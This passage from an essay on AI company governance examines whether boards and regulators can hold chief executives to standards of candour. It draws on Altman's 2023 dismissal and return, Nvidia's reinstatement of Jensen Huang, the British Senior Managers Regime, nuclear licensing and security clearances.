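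The hazards were also better understood in most of these cases. Boeing's directors knew that two planes had crashed, and investigators could trace the cause. Rickover's engineers knew how a reactor could overheat. An AI leader may have to answer for releasing a model that has hurt nobody yet, based on forecasts that experts dispute. Asilomar is the closest match, since scientists there were also arguing about harms that no one had seen. But biologists could test their fears with small experiments, such as measuring whether weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and they settled much of the argument within a few years. Such experiments may reveal much less about what a far more capable AI model will do.

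These cases are also famous because something dramatic happened, which makes them a poor sample. In the late 1960s Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice president of the Japanese power company Tohoku Electric, urged it to build its Onagawa nuclear plant almost 15 metres above the sea, higher than some of his colleagues thought necessary. In 2011, 25 years after his death, a tsunami reached about 13 metres at Onagawa, and the plant shut down safely. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi, which stood on lower ground. Without the tsunami, hardly anyone outside the company would know Hirai's name, and the extra height might have looked like a waste of money. If an AI executive cancels a dangerous release, there will usually be no disaster to judge her decision by.

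## Boards and owners as judges of a chief executive

A company's directors are better placed than anyone else to judge its chief executive before a disaster, because they see many of her decisions as she makes them and can normally dismiss her. Whether they could do so at a frontier AI developer depends first on who chooses them.

### Who can remove the leaders

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Could anyone remove the leader? |
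|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Yes, but a dismissal in 2023 lasted five days |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority, and other stockholders elect the rest | In principle, though nobody has publicly tried |
| Google | Stockholders of its parent, Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin have held slightly more than half the votes | Yes, if the two founders don't object |
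| Meta | Stockholders, with Zuckerberg casting about 60% of the votes | Only with his consent |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Stockholders, with Musk casting a large majority of the votes | Only with his consent |

Since its restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI has had two boards, one for the foundation and one for the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can replace them at any time, and those directors can dismiss Altman. But when the arrangement began, nearly the same people sat on both boards, Altman among them, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. The foundation also received about a quarter of the company's shares, so it has a financial reason to avoid a crisis. On safety matters, OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general let directors consider only the mission, but it isn't clear whether dismissing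 a chief executive who had misled the board would count as a safety matter.

Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic gave the trust a special class of shares with the right to elect most of the board, so the trustees would not need investors' approval to choose directors willing to remove Amodei. But Anthropic disclosed in its 2023 explanation of the trust that a large enough majority of the other stockholders could change the trustees' powers without their agreement. The company meant this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, but investors could also use it to protect a chief executive they liked.

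Pichai is probably the easiest of the five chief executives to replace, since he didn't found Google and doesn't hold a founder's block of votes. Hassabis works for him. At Meta and SpaceX, the founders have enough control that removing them is impractical. A director who voted to dismiss Zuckerberg could lose her seat at the next election.

A standard that relies on the board would therefore do little to constrain the leader of Meta or SpaceX. It might do more where the leader lacks the votes to protect himself. Two boards in that position have each parted with a famous chief executive, then taken him back within two weeks.

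### Altman's dismissal and return

In 2023 a nonprofit board of six controlled OpenAI. Its directors owed their duties to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors, so they had unusual legal freedom to act against the owners' wishes. On November 17 four of them dismissed Altman, who was also a director, and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for them to do their job, but they gave no example in public.

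Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted to dismiss Altman. Many employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal had put in doubt a planned sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

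The new directors hired a law firm, WilmerHale, which finished its review in March 2024 after dozens of interviews. OpenAI said the firm had concluded that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, that the directors had acted in good faith and within their discretion, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI also said the firm had found that the dispute did not arise from concerns about product safety or the company's finances. OpenAI published only a short summary, without findings about particular statements, so outsiders still couldn't tell whether Altman had misled the board.

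Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, gave examples that May. She alleged that the board had learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's release, and that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund. OpenAI has said he had no financial interest in the fund. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, responded by citing the review.

### What journalists and witnesses added

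In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published a 16,000-word investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, with a headline about whether Sam Altman could be trusted. In the podcast episode *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), the two reporters and Kate Klonick, a law professor, discussed possible fraud, safety problems at OpenAI and the national security implications of Altman's dealings in the Gulf. These are journalists' allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Klonick ended by asking whether any of the legal issues could change OpenAI's course. Reporters can gather documents and compare accounts, but they can't compel anyone to answer.

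Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken an agreement to keep OpenAI a charity, and asked the court to remove them. According to The Straits Times' *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*, his lawyer, Steven Molo, cited eight witnesses during the three-week trial in Oakland, including Musk, who said that Altman had misled or lied to others. In a video deposition, a lawyer asked Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, whether by autumn 2023 she had thought Altman was honest. She paused for a long time and answered, "Not always." She also accused him of undermining her and setting other executives against one another. Sutskever testified that he had spent more than a year collecting examples of Altman's failings as a leader.

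Other witnesses supported Altman. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. Documents showed that Altman had billions of dollars invested in companies that worked with OpenAI. Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright about these conflicts of interest, and Altman said that he generally stayed out of decisions where he might have one. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," Altman testified. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reported that when Molo pressed him on a similar answer, "I believe so", Altman changed it to "yes".

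Sworn evidence is better than rumour because witnesses face cross-examination and can go to prison for lying. But most of these witnesses had something at stake. Musk, Murati and Sutskever run companies that compete with OpenAI, Achiam works for Altman, and Taylor chairs the board that has kept him. A memo Murati wrote to Altman in September 2022 is harder to dismiss as the work of a competitor, since she was still his colleague. In the published extracts, however, she complains of panic, chaos and a lack of focus, not dishonesty. The evidence about Altman's honesty is mostly one colleague's word against another's.

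The verdict of May 18, 2026, did not resolve whether Altman had been honest. The advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims as "untimely". The jurors could have reached that verdict even if they disbelieved everything Altman said about his own honesty, although Molo had told them that OpenAI could not win if they didn't believe Altman. Even a ruling on Musk's claims would have concerned the charity's purpose and who profited from it, and might not have addressed what Altman told his directors in 2023.

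The old board's complaint had some basis. The trial showed that two of the company's most senior people had doubts about Altman before the board dismissed him, though it did not show that those doubts were correct.

### Huang's eleven days

Nvidia's board faced the closest recent test of whether directors can hold a celebrated founder to a standard, although Nvidia is a chipmaker and not a frontier AI developer. Jensen Huang had run the company since 1993 but owned only about 3.6% of it. According to the Bulgarian report *Шефът на Nvidia подаде оставка*, published by СЕГА, a majority of the 11 directors could remove him "with or without cause".

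The crisis began on October 29, when the New York Times reported on Jensen Huang's connection with Alice Huang (no relation), an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company that bought Nvidia's chips. On November 8 he told staff that he had been unfaithful to his wife. The board opened an investigation that day and expressed confidence in him, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Three days later the Times reported a second affair, with an Nvidia executive who reported to him.

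The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026) reported that Nvidia's directors accepted Huang's resignation on November 11 and announced it the next day without giving a reason. Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over temporarily. Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became the board's first chair.

On November 17 Huang wrote on X that he would be honoured to return. Hours later, Jones told investors the board did not intend to reinstate him. He said Huang had resigned voluntarily after disclosing "personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct", according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's board chair says the company is not considering reinstating Jensen Huang*. Five days later the remaining directors voted unanimously to bring him back as chief executive, president and director, and announced the decision on November 23.

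### What Huang admits and what he denies

Nvidia's board had reason to ask about both of Huang's affairs without judging his marriage, since one was with a customer's executive and the other with a subordinate. In *‘I take full responsibility’*, his prepared statement to members of Congress on December 1, Huang admitted that he "fell short of the standards expected of everyone at Nvidia" and that his affairs had brought turmoil to the company. At a Senate hearing two days later, he acknowledged both relationships. He conceded that he had not told the board or the government about Alice Huang, according to AP's *Nvidia’s Huang faces bruising questions over affairs, chip smuggling*. He said their sexual relationship had lasted from late 2024 until early 2026.

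The claims about espionage remain unproven. US officials reportedly concluded that Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing, which the Chinese government denies. In November Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy. The department is also investigating whether chips that Megaspeed bought ended up in China illegally. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang denies that he thought she was a spy and says he doesn't believe he gave her sensitive information. He accepts that smugglers have taken computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, but denies that Nvidia knowingly sold to anyone who was diverting them.

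His testimony was sometimes hard to check. In nearly 12 hours before the House committees, he said "I do not recall" 138 times, according to the committees' count, reported in KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times when questioned* (2026). The count proves little, because lawyers often advise witnesses not to guess. He also testified that he routinely deleted his messages. That is a bigger problem for a board, because messages are among the few records that could show what a chief executive knew at the time.

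### The reasons the directors gave

In its announcement, Nvidia gave two main reasons for reinstating Huang. After a series of meetings, the directors were satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead". They were also confident that his return posed no national security risk, based on "input from senior levels of the United States government".

The national security reason has some merit. A board can't find out what intelligence agencies know, so it makes sense to ask officials who can. But Huang testified that Vice President JD Vance had telephoned him, and that he then told the directors the administration was willing to reassure them. Huang, who was under investigation, had thus helped to arrange evidence in his own favour. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly SEC Filing, Flags Material Control Weaknesses* also reported that the Energy Department decided to revoke his security clearance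 after he resigned, which seems at odds with the administration's assurance.

It is harder to see how the directors could have been satisfied about candour, because their own investigation was still examining his relationship with Alice Huang. Nada Kakabadse, a professor at Henley Business School, argued in The Straits Times' *Nvidia board's Jensen Huang reversal raises doubts about independence, critics say* that the board had reached its verdict "before the evidence is in". The directors may have meant only that he answered their questions frankly in November. If so, they were judging how he behaved after the press had exposed him, when silence would no longer have helped him.

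Neither reason dealt with the code of conduct, which Jones had cited on November 17. On December 4, 11 days after the directors had vouched for Huang's candour, Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission that its senior management had not been candid enough and had failed to report relationships as company policy required. It blamed a poor "tone at the top" for serious weaknesses in its internal controls and delayed its quarterly report, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia delays quarterly filing, admits management failings*. The company added that these weaknesses had not caused errors in its published accounts.

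### New committees and a continuing inquiry

Besides changing its mind about Huang, the board set up a committee of independent directors to oversee national security and export controls. It also decided to hire Nvidia's first chief compliance officer, who would report to the board's governance committee. The directors promised to finish their investigation, which by December also covered Huang's relationships with Nvidia employees, possible export violations, and a former executive's relationship with someone at another customer.

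A week after Huang's return, Nvidia made its compliance officer report to the chief executive as well as the board. A new chief security officer and a new head of intelligence will also report to Huang, according to IBTimes UK's *'Does Not Intend to Reinstate'* (2026). The compliance change gives Huang some authority over an official whose job includes checking whether executives disclose their conflicts of interest, though reporting to the chief executive is common in ordinary times.

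Nvidia's other new measure depends less on anyone's character. Foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI must now use Nvidia's software to verify where their chips are. If the software works and customers can't fool it, Nvidia will learn more about smuggling from it than from a chief executive's assurance.

### How staff, investors and government pressed each board

OpenAI's employees could credibly threaten to leave because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and losing the researchers would have left the board with little to govern.

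At Nvidia, supporters organised an open letter that drew more than 200,000 signatures. They asked the board to reinstate Huang during the investigation, disclose its scope, and explain the evidence against him, according to The Indian Express's *Inside the Elon Musk-backed petition seeking Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia*. About 10,000 signatories described themselves as current employees, though nobody had verified this. Head Topics' *Elon Musk, Uber co-founder among 158,000 calling for Jensen Huang's return* put an earlier count of 7,500 at 18% of the workforce, so 10,000 would be about 24%. That is large but far below the support at OpenAI, and the published demands did not include a threat to quit.

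Investors put more visible pressure on Nvidia, because its shares trade every day. The shares fell by about 11% between the resignation and November 17, even though the company was about to report quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, roughly double that of a year earlier. They closed 31.5% higher on the day Huang returned. The analyst Dan Ives thought the board "had no choice" (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*).

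The rally did not last. Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, reported that the shares opened that day at $165.57, up 33%, which implies a previous price of about $124. By December 4, after two days of questioning in Congress and reports that the quarterly filing would be late, the shares had fallen to $138.81, according to dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA Delays Quarterly Filing Following Internal Review* (2026). That fall erased more than three-fifths of the first day's gain. Directors who relied on the market's reaction would have seen it change within two weeks.

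Some investors objected to the reinstatement itself. Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who helps manage pension funds holding about five million Nvidia shares, said the directors had "proven they're not independent". The funds own a tiny fraction of the company, though, and could only complain or vote at the annual meeting in June.

The greatest difference between the two cases is the government's role. It played no visible part in Altman's return, but President Donald Trump publicly called for Huang's reinstatement and took credit for it, saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." He would not say whether he had joined the board's meeting, but The Straits Times' *Nvidia scandal reveals cracks in US corporate governance* described reports that he had telephoned to argue Huang's case.

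Nvidia needs export licences from Trump's administration to sell its best chips in China, so the company had a commercial reason to heed his opinion. But his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said a week earlier that Nvidia should look outside the company for its next chief executive. Members of Congress from both parties condemned the reinstatement, and the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee said he was willing to subpoena the directors.

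### Too weak, or too hasty

One explanation for both reversals is that the boards were too weak to enforce a standard. Each had the legal power to part with its chief executive and a stated reason for doing so. But OpenAI's board gave way to the company's staff and Microsoft, and the other board gave way to the president, though none of them had a vote on the matter. Neither board waited for an investigation to show that its reason had been mistaken. On this account, both leaders had founder control through influence, without the votes that Zuckerberg and Musk have.

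Defenders of Altman and Huang answer that the boards corrected hasty decisions. OpenAI's directors surprised their own staff and main investor, offered no evidence, and apparently had no plan for what came next. WilmerHale later concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Nvidia's directors accepted Huang's resignation three days after expressing confidence in him, largely because of newspaper reports. The open letter's signatories reasonably complained that suspicion about Alice Huang was not proof. Travis Kalanick, the former head of Uber, accepted that Huang had erred but thought he had done nothing that "rises to the bar" of losing his job.

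OpenAI's directors were both hasty and weak. They handled Altman's dismissal badly, and a better-prepared board might have chosen a milder remedy. But they let him return because the company was about to collapse, not because anyone had shown that he had been candid. The review could not have justified his return, because it came more than three months later.

The evidence of weakness is stronger at Nvidia. Haste might explain why the directors wanted to reconsider the suspicion of espionage, but not why they set aside the code of conduct, since Huang admitted the affairs and the company later confirmed that its leaders had broken the disclosure rules. If the directors thought they had acted too quickly, they could have kept him on leave until their investigators finished. They may have given in to the strongest pressure both times, first from the press and then from the president.

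The directors have a fair defence, though. They owe their fiduciary duty to the company and its stockholders, and a hostile White House could have done the company great damage. Fred Ashton of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, said that the board was in "an impossible position", although he also thought the directors should resign. Lawrence Cunningham, who studies corporate governance at the University of Delaware, considers the case an aberration that is a poor guide to most American boards. He may be right about most companies, but presidents are likely to take a close interest in who runs a frontier AI developer, so the same thing could easily happen at one.

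### What would tell them apart

Reinstating a chief executive is, by itself, poor evidence of whether a board is weak or is correcting a mistake. Suppose, using invented figures, that a weak board brings back a popular leader 90% of the time, whatever he did. A careful board brings him back only if it finds that his removal was a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If the two kinds of board are equally common, a board that reinstates its leader has a 75% chance of being weak (0.9 divided by 0.9 + 0.3). If published findings show that the removal was a mistake, that chance falls to about 47%. If they show that the removal was justified, the board is certainly weak, because a careful board would not have reinstated him.

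Outsiders therefore need the findings. OpenAI's summary was too general for this purpose, and Nvidia has promised to finish its investigation but has not promised to publish the results. Companies have good reasons not to publish everything, since a full report could help people suing them and expose the private lives of employees who did nothing wrong. A board could still publish, without naming the employee, what the chief executive had to disclose, when he disclosed it, and whether anything he told the directors was false.

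Findings are more useful if the board has agreed in advance on the grounds for removal. Kalanick appealed to a standard that nobody had defined. A board could write into the chief executive's contract that hiding a conflict of interest leads to paid leave and an outside inquiry, and that a proven lie to the board about safety leads to dismissal. If the board later reinstated a leader without disproving the grounds for removal, it would have to admit it was making an exception. Fixed grounds can be too rigid, so directors should be free to depart from them if they publish a reason.

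Having a prepared successor matters most because it determines what enforcing the standard would cost. Analysts warned that removing Huang could cut Nvidia's share price by about 20%, or $800 billion at its rough value of $4 trillion. Suppose the directors of such a company believed that keeping an untrustworthy leader would eventually cost $300 billion. They would keep him, and on purely financial grounds they would be right. If a trusted successor limited the fall to 5%, or $200 billion, they should dismiss him for the same conduct.

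Huang had about 60 people reporting directly to him and no named successor. He told the House committees that he brings "something special to the company" and that Nvidia prefers to develop a pool of candidates. A pool can work, and naming a successor may start a rivalry or drive away the people passed over. But a board will find it hard to enforce any rule against its chief executive if it can't say who would take over at short notice. Senator Bill Hagerty, a Republican from Tennessee, gave the directors "an F on corporate governance" for this failure, according to The Straits Times' *As Huang falters before lawmakers, Nvidia board confronts governance test*.

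The chief executive usually strongly influences who becomes a plausible successor, so the directors need to meet the candidates without him present. They could also have a deputy run the company for a few weeks each year, which would show investors and staff that it can manage without him. This would be far less disruptive than either crisis was.

None of these measures would let a board remove Zuckerberg or Musk. Directors at Meta or SpaceX could still publish what they find, and resign if the founder ignores it, but only someone outside the company could force him out.

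## Fitness tests set by regulators

A founder who controls most of a company's votes could still lose his job if the law required official approval to hold it. Regulators in some industries already give or refuse such approval through a fitness test, an assessment of whether a person is honest and competent enough for a post. British finance has one of the most developed versions. American nuclear licensing and security clearances work differently, and both have led to public disputes about character.

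### Senior managers in British finance

Since March 2016, British banks have needed approval under the Senior Managers Regime before appointing a chief executive. Two regulators share the work. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound. The regime expanded to insurers in 2018 and to about 48,000 other firms in December 2019, according to the FCA.

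The Bank of England's *Senior Managers Regime* lists three criteria: honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. The firm applies, and the candidate also signs the application. The firm must check for a criminal record, get references from earlier employers and explain why it thinks the candidate is fit. It must also disclose anything that might count against the candidate, and the regulators may treat an omission as evidence of current dishonesty. The regulators often interview candidates for the top jobs at the largest firms.

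For the most important posts at banks and insurers, the PRA decides whether to approve a candidate but needs the FCA's consent. The regulators have three months, not counting time spent waiting for information. If they intend to refuse, they send a warning notice with their reasons, and the candidate can reply and later appeal to an independent court, the Upper Tribunal. Approved managers must stay fit while they hold the post. If they don't, the regulators can fine them, restrict what they do, withdraw approval or ban them from the industry.

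Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, reached the last of these stages. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* reports that the regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. He kept his job. In 2023 the FCA decided to ban him from senior posts because of a letter that Barclays had sent it about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley appealed, but in June 2025 the Upper Tribunal upheld the ban because he had recklessly approved the letter, which contained misleading statements.

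British regulators have rarely used the regime against misconduct unrelated to money. In 2022 the FCA said that since the regime began it had opened four investigations into individuals over matters such as bullying and harassment. Its new rules on such conduct took effect on September 1, 2026, according to Travers Smith's *Reform Of The SMCR* (2026).

### Refusals, withdrawals and investigations

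The regulators almost never formally refuse a candidate. In 2020 the FCA refused three applications, while firms or candidates withdrew 323. Before the present regime, between April 2007 and the end of 2012, the FCA's predecessor refused 30 people, about one in 7,566, according to COVER's *Regulator approves 99.9% of workers since financial crisis*. Firms withdrew more than 7,000 applications over the same period, many of them after close scrutiny, a spokeswoman said.

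In 2023/24 the FCA approved more than 6,000 applications for senior posts, while about 500, or 8% of the total, were withdrawn, rejected or refused, according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA reports on secondary objective progress* (2024). Some candidates probably withdrew because they expected to fail, and others because they had found another job. The test may also discourage people from applying at all. Counting only refusals therefore understates the test's effect, while counting every withdrawal may overstate it. Neither figure shows how many unfit people passed.

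Punishment is also rare. Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* cited the consultancy Bovill's count of 64 investigations and one enforcement action, though more than half of the investigations were still open. Mondaq's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality* reported that 20 of 24 completed investigations into senior managers ended without formal action. The FCA opened 12 such investigations in 2022 and 11 in 2023 but only one in the first ten months of 2024, according to HSF Kramer (2024).

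These figures would look much the same whether managers had become more careful or the regulators were missing most misconduct. In *PS12/26* (2026), the PRA says the regime is widely thought to have made finance safer. But the PRA helps run the regime, and there is no comparable group of British banks outside it to check the claim against.

### When employers do the checking

The British government now wants to halve the cost of complying with the regime. Firms must certify each year that nearly 170,000 people below the senior managers are fit for their jobs. *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that several firms told HM Treasury the certificate had become a formality. On October 22, 2026, the regulators proposed to abolish certification. They also proposed that firms check some senior appointees themselves, including heads of internal audit, and only notify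 the regulator, according to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026).

Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) reported that the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority expects about 43% fewer applications for approval under planned changes to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Chief executives, finance chiefs, risk chiefs and chairs would still need approval. The changes depend on a bill before Parliament and would take effect in the second half of 2027. A minority of respondents to the Treasury's consultation objected that regulators are more impartial than firms, which might appoint unsuitable people under pressure from a parent company.

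This worry has proved realistic in England's National Health Service. Since 2014, its hospital trusts have had to make sure that their directors are fit and proper. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, checks whether a trust has followed a proper process but does not assess the directors itself. The government asked the barrister Tom Kark to review the test. In their February 2019 report, he and Jane Russell concluded that it did not ensure that directors were fit for their posts or stop unfit ones from moving to other trusts.

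Kark and Russell recommended common standards of competence, a central database of directors' qualifications and history, mandatory references, and a body with the power to bar directors for serious misconduct. They also wanted to delete wording that disqualified anyone who had been "privy to" serious misconduct, which could include someone who discovered and reported it. The government accepted the standards and the database at once, but until July 2025 it did not promise a law allowing NHS managers to be barred.

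Letting a company test its own leaders would be a worse problem at an AI company than at a hospital trust. At Meta or SpaceX, the directors would be certifying the founder, whose votes they depend on for their seats. If a company rejected a candidate and kept its reasons private, a competitor could hire her without knowing about them. A fitness test therefore needs an outside judge and a record that other employers can consult.

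### Character in nuclear licensing

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may consider an applicant's character as well as its technical and financial qualifications. The applicant is usually a company, so officials infer its character from how its managers and staff behave. They rely on the application, inspections, investigations and sworn testimony. If someone with a stake in the outcome, such as a neighbour of the plant, contests the licence, a board of administrative judges can hold a hearing. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court. The NRC can revoke a licence if the application contained an important false statement.

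The longest argument about a company's character began after the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on March 28, 1979. Unit 1, next to it, was undamaged and out of service for refuelling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered that it stay shut until hearings had settled whether the same company could run it safely.

New evidence of dishonesty emerged during the hearings. In 1981 two shift supervisors cheated on the NRC's examinations for reactor operators. A former operator alleged that before the accident the staff of Unit 2 had falsified tests of how fast cooling water was leaking, because a bad result could have forced them to shut the reactor down. In February 1984 the operating company, Metropolitan Edison, pleaded guilty to one criminal charge over the leak tests and no contest to six others. The prosecutor said he had no evidence that the company's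 directors or top officers had taken part in the falsification or known about it.

Local opponents argued that a company whose staff had lied about safety tests should not run another reactor. Voters in three nearby counties had opposed the restart by about two to one in a non-binding 1982 referendum. The owners answered that they had set up a new company to run the plant, replaced senior managers and retrained the operators.

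In May 1985 the commissioners voted 4 to 1 for a restart. They defined character as candour, truthfulness, willingness to follow the rules and acceptance of responsibility for public safety. They considered conduct rationally connected to running a reactor safely and weighed its whole pattern, including what the company had done to correct its failures. James Asselstine dissented because he wanted further hearings on the managers' integrity first. A federal appeals court upheld the decision. Unit 1 restarted that October, more than six years after the accident, and ran until 2019 without a comparable one.

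The commissioners defined character well, because their definition covered only what was relevant to safety. Their remedy was cruder, because it barred all of Unit 2's former operating crews, honest or not, from responsible jobs at Unit 1 unless the NRC gave permission. The NRC later investigated what individual operators had done. A character requirement for companies also failed to prevent the deception at Davis-Besse in 2001. Under a 1991 rule, the NRC can also ban individuals who commit deliberate misconduct.

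### Security clearances

A security clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information. *A Security Clearance, a CEO, and Unanswered Questions* (The Steady State and Cash, 2026) explains that the US government decides separately whether a company is eligible for classified work, whether a person is eligible, and whether that person needs to know a particular secret. Officials judge the person against 13 guidelines, covering matters such as foreign influence, debt, drug use and honesty. An affair matters mainly if it exposes someone to coercion or shows poor judgement.

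Applicants for a security clearance first fill in a form of about 130 pages, listing their jobs, travel and foreign contacts. Investigators then check records and interview people who know the applicant. The agency resolves any doubt in favour of national security, as Oppenheimer's judges did in 1954. If the Energy Department wants to refuse someone, that person can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge and then appeal to a panel. Since the Supreme Court decided *Department of the Navy v. Egan* in 1988, courts have rarely reconsidered whether an agency was right about the person. An agency can also end a clearance because the holder no longer needs it. This doesn't imply misconduct, and the holder has no right to a hearing.

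Jensen Huang of Nvidia received a Q clearance, the Energy Department's equivalent of top secret, in 2019 because of his company's work on supercomputers at Los Alamos, according to a CNN report that Hindustan Times relayed in *Jensen Huang’s security clearance that helped him access US’s nuclear secrets, revoked* (2026). Clearance holders must report a continuing relationship with a foreign national if it involves affection or intimacy. Huang admits that he did not report his affair with the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang. He testified on December 3, 2026, that his lawyers had advised him that he "did not have to disclose Alice in the form".

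Huang said he consulted the lawyers after the news broke, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s new revelations on affairs expose security blindspot* (2026), so their advice can't explain why he had said nothing earlier. He also said other people had filled in the form. The form may have been accurate if he last submitted one before the relationship began, but the duty to report continues afterward. David Laufman, a former Justice Department counterintelligence official, said Huang had an obligation to disclose the relationship while it lasted. No official body has announced a finding that Huang broke the rules.

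Whether he had that duty depends on when the clearance ended, and the reports conflict. CBS News' *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* (2026) cites three sources who said the Energy Department's nuclear agency rescinded it in mid-November 2026, shortly after he resigned. Antena 3's *Șeful Nvidia, Jensen Huang, avea acces la „informaţii ultrasecrete” despre programul nuclear* reports that it expired in March 2026. Engadget's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang reportedly had high-level US security clearance* dates the clearance from 2019 to 2025. The New Republic's *Nvidia CEO Had Nuclear Access While He Was Dating Alleged Chinese Spy* dates it from 2019 to 2024, but also mentions top-level access until March 2026.

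Huang said the affair ran from late 2024 to early 2026. He had little or nothing to report if his clearance lapsed in 2024, but he held it throughout the affair if it lasted until November 2026. The CBS account is the most convincing because CBS had three sources of its own. The outlets that give earlier dates were all summarising the same CNN report, in which one source also called the revocation recent. Huang told senators he was "not sure" whether he still had the clearance.

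Nobody has publicly explained why it ended, either. Representative Gregory Meeks told CNN that the intelligence officials he had heard from did not make the reason clear. If the agency ended it because Huang had left his job, the decision has no bearing on his honesty, whereas a revocation for failing to report the affair would be substantial evidence of dishonesty.

His case shows a weakness of self-reporting. Representative Brian Mast said after a private interview that Huang knew "essentially nothing" about his clearance, including the duty to report relationships. A House committee said Huang had admitted that Alice Huang was alone with his phone and laptop in China at least once, the sort of exposure prompt reporting is meant to prevent. People who set out to deceive can avoid detection for much longer. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years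 before his arrest in 2001.

Huang also didn't need the clearance to run Nvidia. The board reinstated him without one, and CBS reported that he could stay on the president's science council without one too. The government uses clearances to control access to its secrets, and they give it no say over who runs a company. Senator Tim Scott told Huang, "Your moral failings are your own," but said that endangering national security was the Senate's business, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). An AI regulator would need a similar limit on what it could ask.

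### How often a good test would be wrong

Suppose that 100 people apply for senior posts and 10 of them are unfit. A regulator's test rejects eight of the unfit applicants and nine of the 90 fit ones. The test is good, since only two of the 83 people who pass are unfit, but nine of the 17 people it rejects, or 53%, are fit. Fit candidates so outnumber unfit ones that even a low error rate among them produces more than half of the rejections.

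The regulator can change how much evidence it requires before it rejects someone, but it then exchanges one kind of error for the other:

| Threshold | Unfit people rejected (of 10) | Fit people rejected (of 90) | Share of rejected people who were fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 | 2 | 29% |
| Middle | 8 | 9 | 53% |
| Strict | 9 | 27 | 75% |

The best threshold depends on *F*, the harm of rejecting a fit person, and *M*, the harm of letting an unfit one through. Moving from the lenient threshold to the middle one stops three more unfit people and rejects seven more fit ones, which is worthwhile if *M* is more than about 2.3 times *F*. Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one stops one more unfit person and rejects 18 more fit ones, which is worthwhile only if *M* is more than 18 times *F*. If *M* is nine times *F*, the middle threshold is the best of the three.

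A regulator can do better by using the strict threshold only to decide whom to investigate. That selects nine unfit people and 27 fit ones. Suppose a full inquiry then clears 24 of the 27 fit people and mistakenly clears one of the nine unfit ones. The regulator rejects eight unfit people, as many as at the middle threshold, and three fit ones instead of nine.

Full inquiries are too expensive for the thousands of applications that British regulators handle each year, but a test for AI leaders might cover only a dozen posts. With the same error rates at the middle threshold, the regulator would expect to reject about two of 12 candidates, one of whom would actually be fit. It could not measure those error rates, because nobody would learn how the rejected candidates would have done, and if two posts fell vacant each year, it would take 50 years to see 100 candidates.

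With so few cases, a score and a pass mark would give false precision. The regulator should instead decide each case on its own facts and give written reasons. These should state which incidents it relied on, how strong the evidence is, how the candidate responded, and why a milder condition would not be enough. A judge can check these reasons for mistakes even in a single case.

### A test for AI executives

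Most proposals for licensing AI concern companies or models. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license work on AI above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would require companies to get a licence to develop advanced models. The conditions included risk management, testing before release and incident reporting. The framework also called for strict rules on conflicts of interest, but these were for the licensing body's staff. Hendrycks's suggestion that the government might block utilitarians' influence at AI companies is closer to a test of people, but it would judge their beliefs.

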